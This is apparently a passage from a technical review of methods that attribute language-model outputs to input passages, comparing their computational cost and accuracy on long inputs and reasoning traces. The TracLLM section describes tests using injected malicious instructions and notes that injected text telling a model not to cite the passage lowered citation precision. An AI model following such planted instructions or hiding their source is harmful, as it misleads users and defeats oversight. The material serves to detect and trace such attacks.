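Here Attention_h(i) is the attention that head h pays to source i, averaged over the response. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so its explainer has 1,024 coefficients θ_h, compared with roughly 110 million parameters in a BERT explainer.

Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B 0.1, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging the heads gives the sentences similar scores, 0.35 and 0.30. If ablations show that only the first head's weights reflect how much each sentence affects the output, multiplying the heads by coefficients of 1 and 0 and adding the results gives scores of 0.6 and 0.1.

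Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran 32 random ablations of each, keeping each token with probability 1/2 and masking the others in the attention step. For each ablation, they summed the scores of the kept tokens and computed the logit of the response's probability. They then trained the coefficients to maximise the correlation between these sums and logits within each example, starting from equal coefficients, which are equivalent to averaging attention, and taking 1,000 gradient steps.

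Thirty-two ablations would be far too few for an ordinary least-squares fit to the hundreds of tokens in one document. Here, all 64,000 ablations are used to fit the same 1,024 coefficients, so the noise in any single example matters little, as with the noisy Shapley targets.

Because a correlation ignores scale, AT2's scores rank the sources within a text but don't predict how much the log-probability would fall. The scores therefore can't be compared across documents.

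In their main tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four tasks with a supplied context: summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, and MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with passages from retrieved web pages. They used 400 examples per task and attributed each sentence of a response separately. They compared AT2 with the ContextCite procedure at 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations per example, using the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

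AT2 was about as good as the procedure with many ablations, and consistently better than averaged attention and the gradient norm. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention does poorly. The results are in charts without exact values, so it is hard to tell which of the four numbers of ablations AT2 matches. AT2 also did well on sentences, although it had learned its coefficients with single tokens as sources. It was also applied to a reasoning model in a separate test.

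AT2 scored a Llama-3.1-8B response on HotpotQA in less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass, including the time to recompute the attention weights. It is faster still when the weights are saved.

In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to shorten the context for HotpotQA questions, each of which needs two passages and comes with others as distractors. They kept only the highest-scored passages and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when passages were chosen by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question. For this test, they had trained AT2 on HotpotQA itself.

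The method has limits that more training examples would not remove. Like any linear surrogate, it misses interactions between sources. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model produces. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both. If it produces "cat", a passage about dogs may get a high score, even though removing the passage would make "cat" more probable.

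*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies learned attribution to components inside the model, such as attention heads and the layers between them. Its scores show which parts of the network an output relies on, rather than which parts of the text. It did better than integrated gradients and AttnLRP on all ten tasks in one of its comparisons.

### How many attributions repay the training

If training takes C, attributing one text directly takes c, and the explainer takes e, the number of attributions that repays the training, or break-even number, is

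N = C / (c − e)

AT2's training takes about 64,000 forward passes. Against a method with 32 ablations per text, it saves at least 31.5 passes each time, so N is 64,000 / 31.5, or about 2,030. The table applies the formula to the other explainers:

| Explainer | Training | Direct method | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 64,000 passes | 32 ablations | 2,030 |
| AT2 | 64,000 passes | 256 ablations | 250 |
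| BERT explainer, 5,000 Yelp references | 255 GPU-hours | KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 27,500 |
| BERT explainer, 20,000 Yelp references | 1,020 GPU-hours | KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 110,000 |
| BERT explainer, 20,000 Yelp references | 1,020 GPU-hours | 3 permutations | 167,000 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 images | 694 minutes | KernelSHAP | 1,530 |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette images | 146 minutes | KernelSHAP | 130 |

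The rows for the BERT explainer use 184 seconds per reference and exclude the network's training time, which Yang and colleagues don't report. They say that about 5,000 references were enough for good performance, but the correlation of 0.61 appears to come from the full 20,000. The fairest comparison is probably with 3 permutations, which were about equally accurate. Much of the reference time may have gone into shuffling padding tokens. Skipping them could have cut the time per reference to as little as 23 seconds, which would lower the 27,500 in the third row to about 3,500.

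Counting passes also makes AT2 look somewhat more efficient than it is. ContextCite deletes text, so its ablated inputs are about half as long, while AT2 masks tokens during training and still processes the full length. Measured in FLOPs, the break-even number against 32 ablations is closer to 4,100.

A researcher with a hundred documents to examine has no reason to train an explainer, but training one may be worthwhile for a service that attaches attributions to every answer, because it could produce more than 2,000 answers within minutes.

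### New models and unfamiliar texts

Whenever the explained model changes, the count of attributions needed to make up for training starts again. Yang and colleagues say that each model needs its own training set. Each AT2 coefficient applies to a particular attention head, so the coefficients can't be reused for a model with a different architecture. There is also no obvious pattern to copy, since the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread over all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. If a model stays in service for six months, AT2 needs about 11 attributions a day to save as much computation as its training used, compared with running 32 ablations per attribution. The BERT explainer with 5,000 references needs about 150 a day. Starting from the previous version's explainer might reduce the training needed for a lightly updated model, but neither paper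 tries this.

Changing how text is removed, or the value function, also requires retraining the explainer, because it has learned the effects of only one kind of ablation.

Explainers can remain useful on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier and its explainer on Yelp and applied both to film reviews from SST-2. The explainer's scores correlated at about 0.50 with the 25-permutation scores and took 0.017 seconds per text. KernelSHAP with 100 samples reached 0.46 in 1.6 seconds, and with 200 samples it did slightly better than the explainer. But restaurant reviews and film reviews share most of their sentiment words, so this is a fairly easy test. Yang and colleagues advise against explaining predictions on new kinds of text without verification.

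AT2 did about as well when trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, as when trained on examples of the task in question. This may be because it has so few coefficients and takes its features from the explained model's own computation on the new text. The BERT explainer receives only the text and must predict the classifier's behavior from it. If a flawed classifier labels every review containing a certain rare word "positive", an explainer that uses only the text can't detect the flaw if the word was absent from its training data. AT2 might detect it if the heads it relies on attend to the word.

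### Detecting a wrong prediction

A learned explainer gives the same scores every time, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't measure their accuracy. Agreement between separately trained explainers is not a much better measure. Yang and colleagues retrained theirs on the full data with different seeds, and the scores correlated at 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. On MNLI, the explainer's scores correlate at about 0.48 with the exact values, so two explainers with unrelated errors would correlate with each other at only about 0.23. Most of the agreement on MNLI must therefore come from shared errors.

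Completeness requires Shapley values to add up to f(N) − f(∅), so predicted values can be checked with two evaluations. A large gap before any correction shows that something is wrong, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the individual scores are right. In the contract example, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to the correct 1.6 even though the scores for A and C are swapped. The check doesn't apply to AT2, whose scores have no required total.

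The top-k drop is a more direct test, takes one more evaluation and works for any explainer. If the drop is close to zero, either the top-ranked sources are not the ones the response depends on, or other sources contain the same information. Removing an equal number of random sources gives a useful comparison. The test can detect a bad explanation, but it hardly tests the scores of lower-ranked sources.

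For the explainer as a whole, one can measure the average error without any accurate reference. Take a sample of texts and compute two independent noisy estimates, t₁ and t₂, of each score, for example from one permutation each. If both are unbiased,

E[(p − t₁)(p − t₂)] = (p − a)²

because the two sampling errors are independent and cancel on average. The mean of this product over many tokens and texts therefore estimates the explainer's mean squared error. A rise in the estimate after a model update, or on a new kind of text, shows that the explainer needs retraining.

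AT2's scores have no fixed scale, so a correlation such as LDS is the better measure for them. Running 256 random ablations on one response in every hundred can show when the coefficients no longer fit, and it adds only about 2.6 forward passes per attribution on average. With this check, AT2 breaks even with running 32 ablations per attribution after about 2,200 attributions, a small increase from about 2,030.

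## Long inputs

A language model may read a 200-page contract or fifty retrieved web pages before it answers. The computation for leave-one-out (LOO) scores quadruples when the text doubles in length, so exact scores soon become impractical.

### Growth with the length of the text

Suppose a text has d sources of T tokens each and the model has P parameters. Removing one source leaves T(d − 1) tokens, so an evaluation takes about 2PT(d − 1) operations. LOO scoring does this for all d sources, for a total of

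2PTd(d − 1)

This count, from Liu and colleagues, omits the evaluation of the full text because the model already computed the response's probability while generating it. It also excludes the question and the response, which are usually short compared with the text.

Leave-one-out (LOO) takes about 2.8 × 10^17 operations for a 70-billion-parameter model and a text of 200 sentences with 50 tokens each. A million-token text has 100 times as many sentences of that length and takes 10,000 times as many operations.

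For other methods, computation grows at different rates as the text gets longer. The table shows the computation each method needs for 200 equal sources, as a multiple of one forward pass over the full text, and how much it grows when the text doubles in length.

| Method | Full-text passes | Growth when the text doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, 25 permutations | about 2,500 | 4 times |
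| LOO | 199 | 4 times |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 16 | 2 times |
| Gradient norm | about 2 | 2 times |
| Each source on its own | 1 | 2 times |

The ContextCite row assumes that 32 ablations are still enough for the longer text. The bound on the number of calls in Liaw and colleagues' derivative sketch doesn't depend on d, but each call still processes the whole text.

Measured times roughly agree with the formula for LOO. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) scored 100-word passages with Llama-3.1-8B. LOO took 192 seconds on texts averaging 11,214 words and 464 seconds on texts averaging 18,409 words. The longer texts had 1.64 times as many words and took 2.4 times as long, slightly less than the 2.7 times the formula predicts.

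The formula underestimates the computation for very long texts because it leaves out the attention step. *Periscope* (2026) notes that this step's computation grows with the square of the input length. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rough count based on its 32 layers of 4,096 numbers per token suggests that attention adds about 16 percent to the total at 10,000 tokens and doubles it at about 60,000. Beyond that, the number of operations for LOO grows almost with the cube of the length.

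### Approximating LOO with AttriBoT

AttriBoT, a system by Liu and colleagues, combines several ways to approximate LOO scores with less computation. One is to reuse the computation that a removal doesn't affect. In a model that reads from left to right, each token's internal vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. The model uses only two of these vectors per layer, the key and the value, when it processes later tokens. If sentence 150 of 200 is removed, the keys and values of the first 149 sentences stay the same, so the software can load them from a cache and run the model only on sentences 151 to 200.

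Caching saves half the operations on average, and the scores stay the same apart from rounding. It doesn't work for encoders such as BERT, whose tokens also attend to later text. It hardly helps ContextCite, because a random ablation usually removes one of the first two sources.

The key-value cache takes up memory in proportion to the length of the text. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) reports a cache of 42 GB for Llama-3-70B with a 128,000-token prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, *HieraSparse* (2026) reports 16 GiB at the model's maximum length, about as much as the model's weights, and more than 125 GiB at a million tokens.

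AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family to compute how probable the response is after each removal. The large model still generates the response. If the smaller model has P′ parameters, this is P/P′ times faster. The method assumes that both models rely on the same sentences. This fails if, for example, the large model learned a fact in training that the small model can only get from the text. Removing the sentence that states the fact would then affect the small model much more than the large one.

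Hierarchical attribution scores paragraphs before sentences. It removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the fraction β of paragraphs with the highest scores, deletes the others, and runs LOO on the sentences of the shortened text. It assumes that removing a whole paragraph has about the same effect as the effects of removing its sentences one at a time, added together. With H sentences per paragraph, the speedup is

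H(d − 1) / [(β²H + 1)d − βH − H]

Pruning uses both models. The stand-in scores every sentence, and the large model then rescores the fraction α with the highest scores, again in a shortened text. The stand-in only has to place the important sentences somewhere in that fraction, so errors in their exact scores matter less. The speedup is

P(d − 1) / [(α²P + P′)d − αP − P′]

For 200 sentences of 50 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model, the formulas give:

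| Method | Operations, in units of 10^16 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | 27.9 | 1 |
| Caching | 13.9 | 2 |
| 8-billion-parameter stand-in | 3.18 | 8.75 |
| Groups of 5 sentences, a tenth retained | 5.73 | 4.9 |
| Pruning with the stand-in, a tenth rescored | 3.45 | 8.1 |

The first stage of hierarchical attribution accounts for nearly all the computation. The model processes the remaining 195 sentences each time one of the 40 groups is removed, for a total of 7,800 sentences. Scoring the 20 retained sentences in the second stage adds only 380, while exact LOO processes 39,800. Larger groups shorten the first stage but leave more sentences for the second. If four groups are retained each time, groups of 10 give a speedup of 7.4 over exact LOO, but groups of 20 give only 4.9, the same as groups of five.

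With a fixed group size, the number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length, so longer texts need larger groups. For a text of 2,000 sentences with four groups retained, groups of 5 sentences are only 5 times faster than exact LOO, while groups of 50 are 34 times faster.

Combining the methods roughly multiplies their speedups. With caching, the 8-billion-parameter stand-in and groups of 5, the example would run about 85 times faster. Using a 1-billion-parameter stand-in instead would raise the total speedup to about 680 times.

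### AttriBoT's speed and accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with about 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0 (Wikipedia articles, averaging 1,592 tokens), HotpotQA (averaging 1,249 tokens) and QASPER (research papers, averaging 4,116 tokens). These texts are short for current models because the comparison required exact LOO scores. For the same reason, the researchers cut the SQuAD articles to ten paragraphs and left out papers with 60 paragraphs or more.

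On HotpotQA, sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter stand-in correlated at 0.94 with those from Llama 70B, and scores from the 1-billion-parameter stand-in correlated at 0.88. Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the summed scores of their sentences. These results support the assumptions behind AttriBoT, although the correlations mainly reflect the few sentences with large scores.

Recall tests pruning more directly. The ten sentences that Llama 8B scored highest included 85 percent of those with outlying scores under Llama 70B. Keeping half of all sentences gave a recall of 90 percent. Pruning to ten sentences therefore loses about one important sentence in seven, and rescoring can't recover it.

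Caching made LOO about 1.6 times faster in practice, compared with 2 times in theory. Combinations of the methods were more than 300 times faster than exact LOO, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Generating a response on HotpotQA took 18 GPU-seconds, so attribution would take roughly 0.6 GPU-seconds.

The clearest figure for the loss of accuracy is from HotpotQA, where AttriBoT ran 300 times faster than exact LOO but had a 10 percent lower mean average precision at finding the sentences that human annotators marked as evidence. However, this comparison tests corroborative attribution, and two models can find the same supporting sentence without depending on it equally. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matched the human annotations better than it matched the large model's own LOO scores, so the loss is probably larger on its intended task of approximating those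 scores.

AttriBoT matched the large model's LOO scores as well as ContextCite did, while using orders of magnitude less computation. But ContextCite doesn't estimate LOO scores, although the paper describes its linear surrogate as an approximation to them. The comparison therefore shows that AttriBoT approximates LOO scores efficiently, but not that it is better than ContextCite at finding the sources that matter.

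A stand-in from another model family also worked, but with somewhat lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B in place of Llama 70B, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in place of Qwen 72B. This result matters to users of closed models, who often can't run a smaller model from the same family themselves.

### TextGenSHAP and MExGen

Coarse-to-fine scoring is older than AttriBoT. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Shapley values for the T5 family of models. It scores documents first, then the sentences of the documents that pass a threshold, and finally the words of the important sentences.

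The method has the model generate an answer to each ablated input. To save time, it stores earlier answers and checks in one pass whether the model would produce one of them again. If not, the model generates the new answer token by token.

With 10 documents and 100 permutations, ordinary permutation sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question on an A100, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With 10 permutations, TextGenSHAP cut the time for T5-XXL, the larger of the two models, from about two hours to five minutes.

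The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Enouen and colleagues used hierarchical Shapley values to reorder retrieved passages and measured the area under the recall curve. On Natural Questions, the area rose from 84.23 to 88.53, but reordering by attention weights reached 88.35. On MIRACL, another retrieval dataset, Shapley reordering lowered the area from 80.18 to 77.33 with the original labels, which cover only ten passages per question. These results don't show that hierarchical Shapley values were worth the extra computation.

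*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a method that uses a similar refinement. It scores sentences, divides the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mix of whole sentences and smaller units. Unlike AttriBoT, MExGen doesn't delete the undivided sentences, so the smaller units keep their original context.

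MExGen can use LOO or either of two methods that remove a few units at a time. One of these, C-LIME, fits a linear model to 5 or 10 ablations per unit. Suppose a text has 100 sentences of 20 words each, and MExGen divides three of the sentences into words after the first round. The second round then scores the other 97 sentences and the 60 words. At 5 ablations per unit, the two rounds take 500 + 785 = 1,285 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for scoring all 2,000 words directly.

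Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20 percent of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how much the output changed from the original. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP library that divides the text into spans, on seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, even though PartitionSHAP had at least as many evaluations. With Llama-3-8B, the area under the curve was 22.4 for C-LIME and 20.2 for PartitionSHAP on short news summaries, 26.4 and 22.1 on longer ones, and 56.4 and 38.5 on SQuAD.

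MExGen with LOO was within about 5 percent of the best version on seven of the eight combinations and 10 percent behind on the other. It takes only one evaluation per unit, so it is probably the better choice for a long text. But the tests used news articles and single paragraphs, so they don't show how well refinement works on a book.

### TracLLM

*TracLLM* looks for the K passages that contribute most to a response. It divides the text into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than K groups, then repeats three steps:

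1. Score each group.
2. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and delete the others.
3. Split each remaining group in half.

The search ends when every group is a single passage. Because the number of groups stays small, the number of evaluations grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The number of tokens read grows only in proportion to the length, since the search discards most of the text in the first few rounds.

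For 200 passages, K = 5 and 20 permutations per round, the search takes at most about 1,160 evaluations, compared with 4,000 for permutation sampling on single passages. The inputs are also shorter on average, so the model processes about a ninth as many tokens.

TracLLM scores each group by averaging only the largest 20 percent of its marginal contributions, where an ordinary Shapley estimate would average all of them, on the grounds that a passage that matters only together with another shows no effect in many orders. It also runs the search with LOO and with each group on its own, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores. This suits a search for the cause of a particular output, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect.

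The main tests inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets, MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, when each method selected five passages. NarrativeQA contains questions about long stories.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | NarrativeQA precision | NarrativeQA recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
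| LOO | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Shapley, 5 permutations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |
| Shapley, 20 permutations | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5.4 |

TracLLM was about as accurate as Shapley sampling with 20 permutations and 5 to 7 times faster. Some instructions ran across two passages, so even the best choice of five passages could not have reached a recall of 1.

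LOO did badly because the five copies are duplicated evidence, which also weakens ContextCite.

Running the model on each passage alone was about 100 times faster than TracLLM. It was also as accurate, because each inserted instruction worked without the others. When the attack needed two passages together, this method's recall was 0.14, while TracLLM's was 0.95. That test used GPT-4o-mini and compared its generated text with the original output instead of using probabilities.

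Asking a model to cite its sources takes only seconds, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. In the MuSiQue attacks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o cite the passages that supported an output. Its precision was 0.74 but fell to 0.56 when the malicious text also told the model not to cite the passage.

AttnTrace (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, is faster than TracLLM. It measures the attention from the response to each passage, averaging over only the tokens with the most attention. It repeats this calculation on random subsets of the passages, because attention is otherwise split among passages that have the same effect. On HotpotQA, its precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and each example took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. Unlike AT2, AttnTrace doesn't need to learn a weight for each attention head.

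### Evidence that grouping misses

A coarse-to-fine search can't recover a source after discarding the group that contains it. It can easily discard relevant groups when the evidence is spread thinly. If 20 sentences in 20 different paragraphs each add 0.3 to the log-probability of the response, they add 6 in total. But each paragraph scores only 0.3, so a search that keeps four paragraphs loses 80 percent of the effect. A paragraph can also score 0 because one sentence supports the response and another counts against it equally strongly.

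Duplicated evidence causes a different error. If paragraphs 3 and 30 both state the answer, removing either one changes nothing, and hierarchical LOO may discard both. If it happens to keep paragraph 3 but discard paragraph 30, the answer in paragraph 3 becomes the only copy and gets a high score in the second stage, though exact LOO would have scored it near 0.

When both copies are in the same paragraph, the first stage finds that paragraph, but the second gives each copy a score near 0. The correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores suggests this is uncommon in HotpotQA.

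The search can also separate sentences that have an effect only in combination, such as A and B in the contract example. If they are in different paragraphs and the search keeps only one of the two paragraphs, the remaining sentence gets a score of 0, although its LOO score in the full text is high.

Shapley values reduce the problem with duplicates. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible passages if K is at least their number and either any one of them is enough for the output or all of them are necessary. The proof doesn't cover sampled values or responses that depend on the passages to varying degrees.

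If more than K passages are responsible, the user can remove those found and search again until the output changes. In a test with ten copies of a malicious instruction, TracLLM needed 2.11 runs on average and reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the text before using LOO. This is easy for exact copies but harder for passages that state the same fact in different words.

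### The longest inputs tested

The longest texts in these accuracy tests were the NarrativeQA stories, which averaged 18,409 words, or about 25,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues also measured running times on artificial texts of up to 40,000 words. At that length, permutation sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM, but they timed only one example per length and didn't measure accuracy. TextGenSHAP handled up to 20,000 tokens.

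The accuracy results on the long stories are for inserted instructions, which have a strong effect and a known location. These good results may not carry over to ordinary answers, for which the evidence may be weaker, partly duplicated and spread over many pages. For ordinary answers, AttriBoT compares its scores with exact scores only on texts up to the length of a research paper, about 4,000 tokens.

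None of these studies measured whether a small stand-in model still agrees with a large one at 100,000 tokens. *Periscope* cites a test of 13 models that supposedly handled 128,000 tokens. When the question and the relevant passage had few words in common, 11 of the models fell below half their short-text accuracy by 32,000 tokens. If a small model stops finding relevant passages at shorter input lengths than a large one does, its attribution scores will miss evidence that the large model still uses.

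Such a test would need exact scores. For an input of 2,000 sentences of 50 tokens each and a 70-billion-parameter model, LOO takes about 2.8 × 10^19 operations per response, excluding attention, and caching would save only half. Exact LOO on a random sample of 100 sentences would take a twentieth of the operations and could still measure the correlation with a stand-in's scores. But if only a few sentences matter, a random sample would probably miss most of them, so the test would also have to include the stand-in's highest-scored sentences.

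## Long outputs and reasoning traces

A 40-sentence answer contains 40 statements that a user may want explained, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The number of model runs doesn't have to grow with the length of the output, because each run scores the whole output. But later sentences depend on earlier ones, and attributions computed from a fixed response leave out any effect the input had on a later sentence by changing the earlier ones.

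### Sharing ablations among output sentences

Let f_k be the log-probability of the k-th sentence of the response, given the ablated context and the original sentences before it. One forward pass gives the log-probability of every response token, so for a 40-sentence response it gives all of f_1 to f_40. With 64 ablations, the user gets a table of 64 rows and 40 columns and fits one linear function to each column. This takes 64 forward passes, while separate ablations for each sentence would take 40 × 64 = 2,560.

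Sharing reduces FLOPs by a slightly smaller factor, because a separate run for an early sentence can stop at the end of that sentence. If 5,000 tokens of context remain after an ablation and the response has 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 37 instead of 40.

Explaining 40 sentences at once takes somewhat more ablations than explaining one. The rule of thumb for sparse surrogates, m > 2s ln d, accounts for the largest chance effect among d irrelevant sources. With 100 sources and 40 response sentences, there are about 4,000 chance effects, so ln 100 becomes ln 4,000. For three influential sources per sentence, the rule then gives 50 ablations instead of 28, so 64 are still enough. However, the errors are related because all 40 explanations use the same ablations. If two sources are removed together in most of the 64 ablations, it will be hard to separate their effects in every explanation.

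Adaptive methods such as CAMAB share less well, because they choose each ablation for one particular output.

A backward pass starts from a single number, so gradient methods need one backward pass per sentence, or 40 after one forward pass. If a backward pass takes four times as long as a forward pass, as the timings for Llama-3.1-8B implied, the 40 take as long as about 160 forward passes. Integrated gradients multiplies the number of backward passes by its number of steps. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, write that explaining one 5,000-token response can take over 10 hours. Attention methods can reuse the same attention weights for every sentence, since each sentence needs only the rows for its own tokens.

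### One claim in a long response

Adding up or averaging the scores for all the sentences can hide the source of a single claim. Suppose a model summarises a contract in 40 sentences. Removing the penalty clause lowers the log-probability of one sentence by 6 and leaves the others unchanged. Removing the clause that defines "the Supplier" lowers the log-probability of every sentence by 0.3. Added up, the definition scores 12 and the penalty clause 6, although a reader who doubts the stated penalty only needs the penalty clause. A source can also score zero overall if it raises the log-probability of one sentence and lowers that of another by the same amount.

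Averaged attention has the same weakness. If a source gets 40 percent of the attention during one sentence and none during the other 39, its average is 1 percent, which is lower than that of a source that gets 2 percent throughout.

Ablations can score each sentence of the output without further evaluations, so there is no reason to settle for a single score for the whole output. With gradient methods there is more reason to do so, because the total takes one backward pass, while scoring 40 sentences separately takes 40.

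### Influence through earlier text

In the contract example, sentence A states that the fee is twice the deposit, and sentence B states that the deposit is 340 euros. Suppose the model writes "The fee is 680 euros. Two payments come to 1,360 euros." Removing B lowers the log-probability of the first sentence by 1. It hardly affects the second, because the model can still double the 680 in the first. B's score for the claim about 1,360 euros is therefore close to 0.

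This score correctly measures B's direct influence on the second sentence, given the first. It misses B's indirect influence through the first sentence. A user needs both to know where the 1,360 came from.

The explanation of the later claim leaves out B's indirect influence, but the total for the whole response still includes it through B's effect on the first sentence.

Pan, Liu and colleagues applied AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B's answers on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. The reasoning tokens received about 80 percent of the attribution at first and over 90 percent as the reasoning got longer. When the model answered directly, 26 percent of the relevant input tokens ranked in the top 10 percent of the input, compared with less than 10 percent when it reasoned first. A random ranking would place 10 percent of them there, so with reasoning the scores were useless for finding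 the evidence.

### Generating the response again

The most direct way to include indirect influence is to remove a source and let the model write a new response. Without B, the model might write that the contract doesn't state the deposit, and 1,360 would not appear.

Generating a response with a cache takes roughly as many FLOPs as scoring one of the same length, but it takes much longer because the model produces the tokens one at a time. With 64 ablations and a reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens, regenerating the trace for every ablation takes 128,000 generation steps, while scoring a fixed trace takes 64 forward passes. Generation is also usually random, so estimating how often the model still reaches the same answer, with a standard error of at most 0.1, takes 25 responses per ablation, or 1,600 traces and 3.2 million tokens in total.

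The new responses also don't match the old one sentence by sentence, so the user can usually compare only the final answers or the overall similarity. The result describes what the model tends to do without the source. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* distinguishes this kind of effect, on the range of possible traces, from effects within one given trace, and says that resampling takes significantly more compute.

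A reasonable compromise would be to first score each source's effect on the whole fixed response, since that total includes effects on intermediate sentences, and then regenerate responses only for the five or so highest-scored sources. Generating 25 responses for each of five sources takes 125 traces.

### Scoring the steps of a reasoning trace

Treating the model's earlier sentences as sources takes less compute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this thought attribution, and they tested AT2 on it with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. They attributed single sentences of the final response to tokens or sentences in the reasoning and any supplied context. They used 400 examples each from DROP and Global Opinions QA, a set of survey questions about world affairs.

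Much as with supplied contexts, AT2 beat averaged attention and the gradient norm and roughly matched running many ablations per example. This was also true with coefficients learned on AGIEval, a collection of problems in law, logic and mathematics. AT2 is by far the fastest method here for a long response, but it traces a claim back only one step. For the claim about 1,360 euros, it would correctly identify the sentence about 680 euros, but not what that sentence was based on.

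AttriCoT, the method of *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, scores the effect of every step on every later step. It splits the prompt into S units and the output into T units, and models the average log-probability per token of output unit t as

f_t = γ_t + Σ_s α_(s,t) · [prompt unit s present] + Σ_(τ<t) β_(τ,t) · [output unit τ present]

Each bracket is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if not. The paper calls these structural equations, a term from causal modelling for equations that express each variable as a function of its causes. AttriCoT removes each of the S + T units once, runs the model, and records the effect on all later units. For a prompt of 10 sentences and an output of 40 steps, this takes 50 passes, plus one for the original text if its log-probabilities are not already available. The passes give 400 scores from prompt to output and 780 between output steps.

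With one removal per unit and no penalty on the coefficients, each equation has as many unknowns as distinct observations, so the regression returns plain leave-one-out (LOO) scores. The usual problem with duplicated evidence therefore applies whenever a trace repeats an intermediate result, which often happens when reasoning models check their work. Adding an equal number of random two-unit removals doubled the number of passes but improved the results by about 1 percent at most.

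The evaluation of AttriCoT covered four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, it removed up to 20 percent of the earlier units in order of score and measured how far the output unit's log-probability fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the area under the curve of this fall was 3 to 19 percent larger for AttriCoT than for the best version of Thought Anchors, which also removes one sentence at a time but compares whole next-token distributions. It was at least 41 percent larger than when a language model ranked the units itself. On the logic puzzles, AttriCoT and Thought Anchors scored nearly the same. AttriCoT has an advantage over Thought Anchors in this test because it computes its scores from the same log-probabilities that the test uses.

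The scores also show when a model returns to the question. The prompt's influence relative to that of earlier reasoning started high, fell, and usually rose again between halfway and about four fifths of the way through the output. The rise came later on harder problems. The paper suggests that the models were checking an answer against the question, but does not test this.

### Following influence over several steps

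A table of scores between steps can be used to trace influence back to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) builds a graph that links each generated sentence to everything before it, with weights that add up to 1, and combines the weights along all paths.

For the 680-euro sentence, contract sentences A, B and C had LOO scores of 1, 1 and 0.6, or shares of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. Suppose 0.9 of the attribution for the 1,360-euro sentence goes to the 680-euro sentence and 0.1 to the user's question. Multiplying the shares along each path gives 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.1 for the question. Attributing the 1,360-euro sentence in one step would have given all three contract sentences scores of about 0.

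These products rank the sources sensibly, but they don't predict the effect of removing one. Without B, the model would probably not have written 680, and the claim about 1,360 would have lost all its support rather than 35 percent of it. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent over methods that relate each output directly to the prompt.

FlashTrace, a method by Pan, Liu and colleagues, reduces the computation for long traces. It builds on information flow routes (IFR), which scores a token by how much a later internal vector would shrink without the token's contribution. Applying IFR to M output tokens one at a time takes on the order of M · N operations, where N is the total number of tokens. FlashTrace first adds up the vectors of all M tokens. A token's contribution to each of them is the same vector multiplied by a different attention weight, so FlashTrace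 adds up the weights and computes the vector once. This reduces the number of operations to the order of N.

The method then repeats the calculation. The first step scores all tokens that precede the final answer. The second step targets the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first. Each step takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Pan, Liu and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods and say that even one repetition improves faithfulness. However, if a token pushes two output vectors in opposite directions, its contributions cancel in the sum, and it may score 0 despite affecting both.

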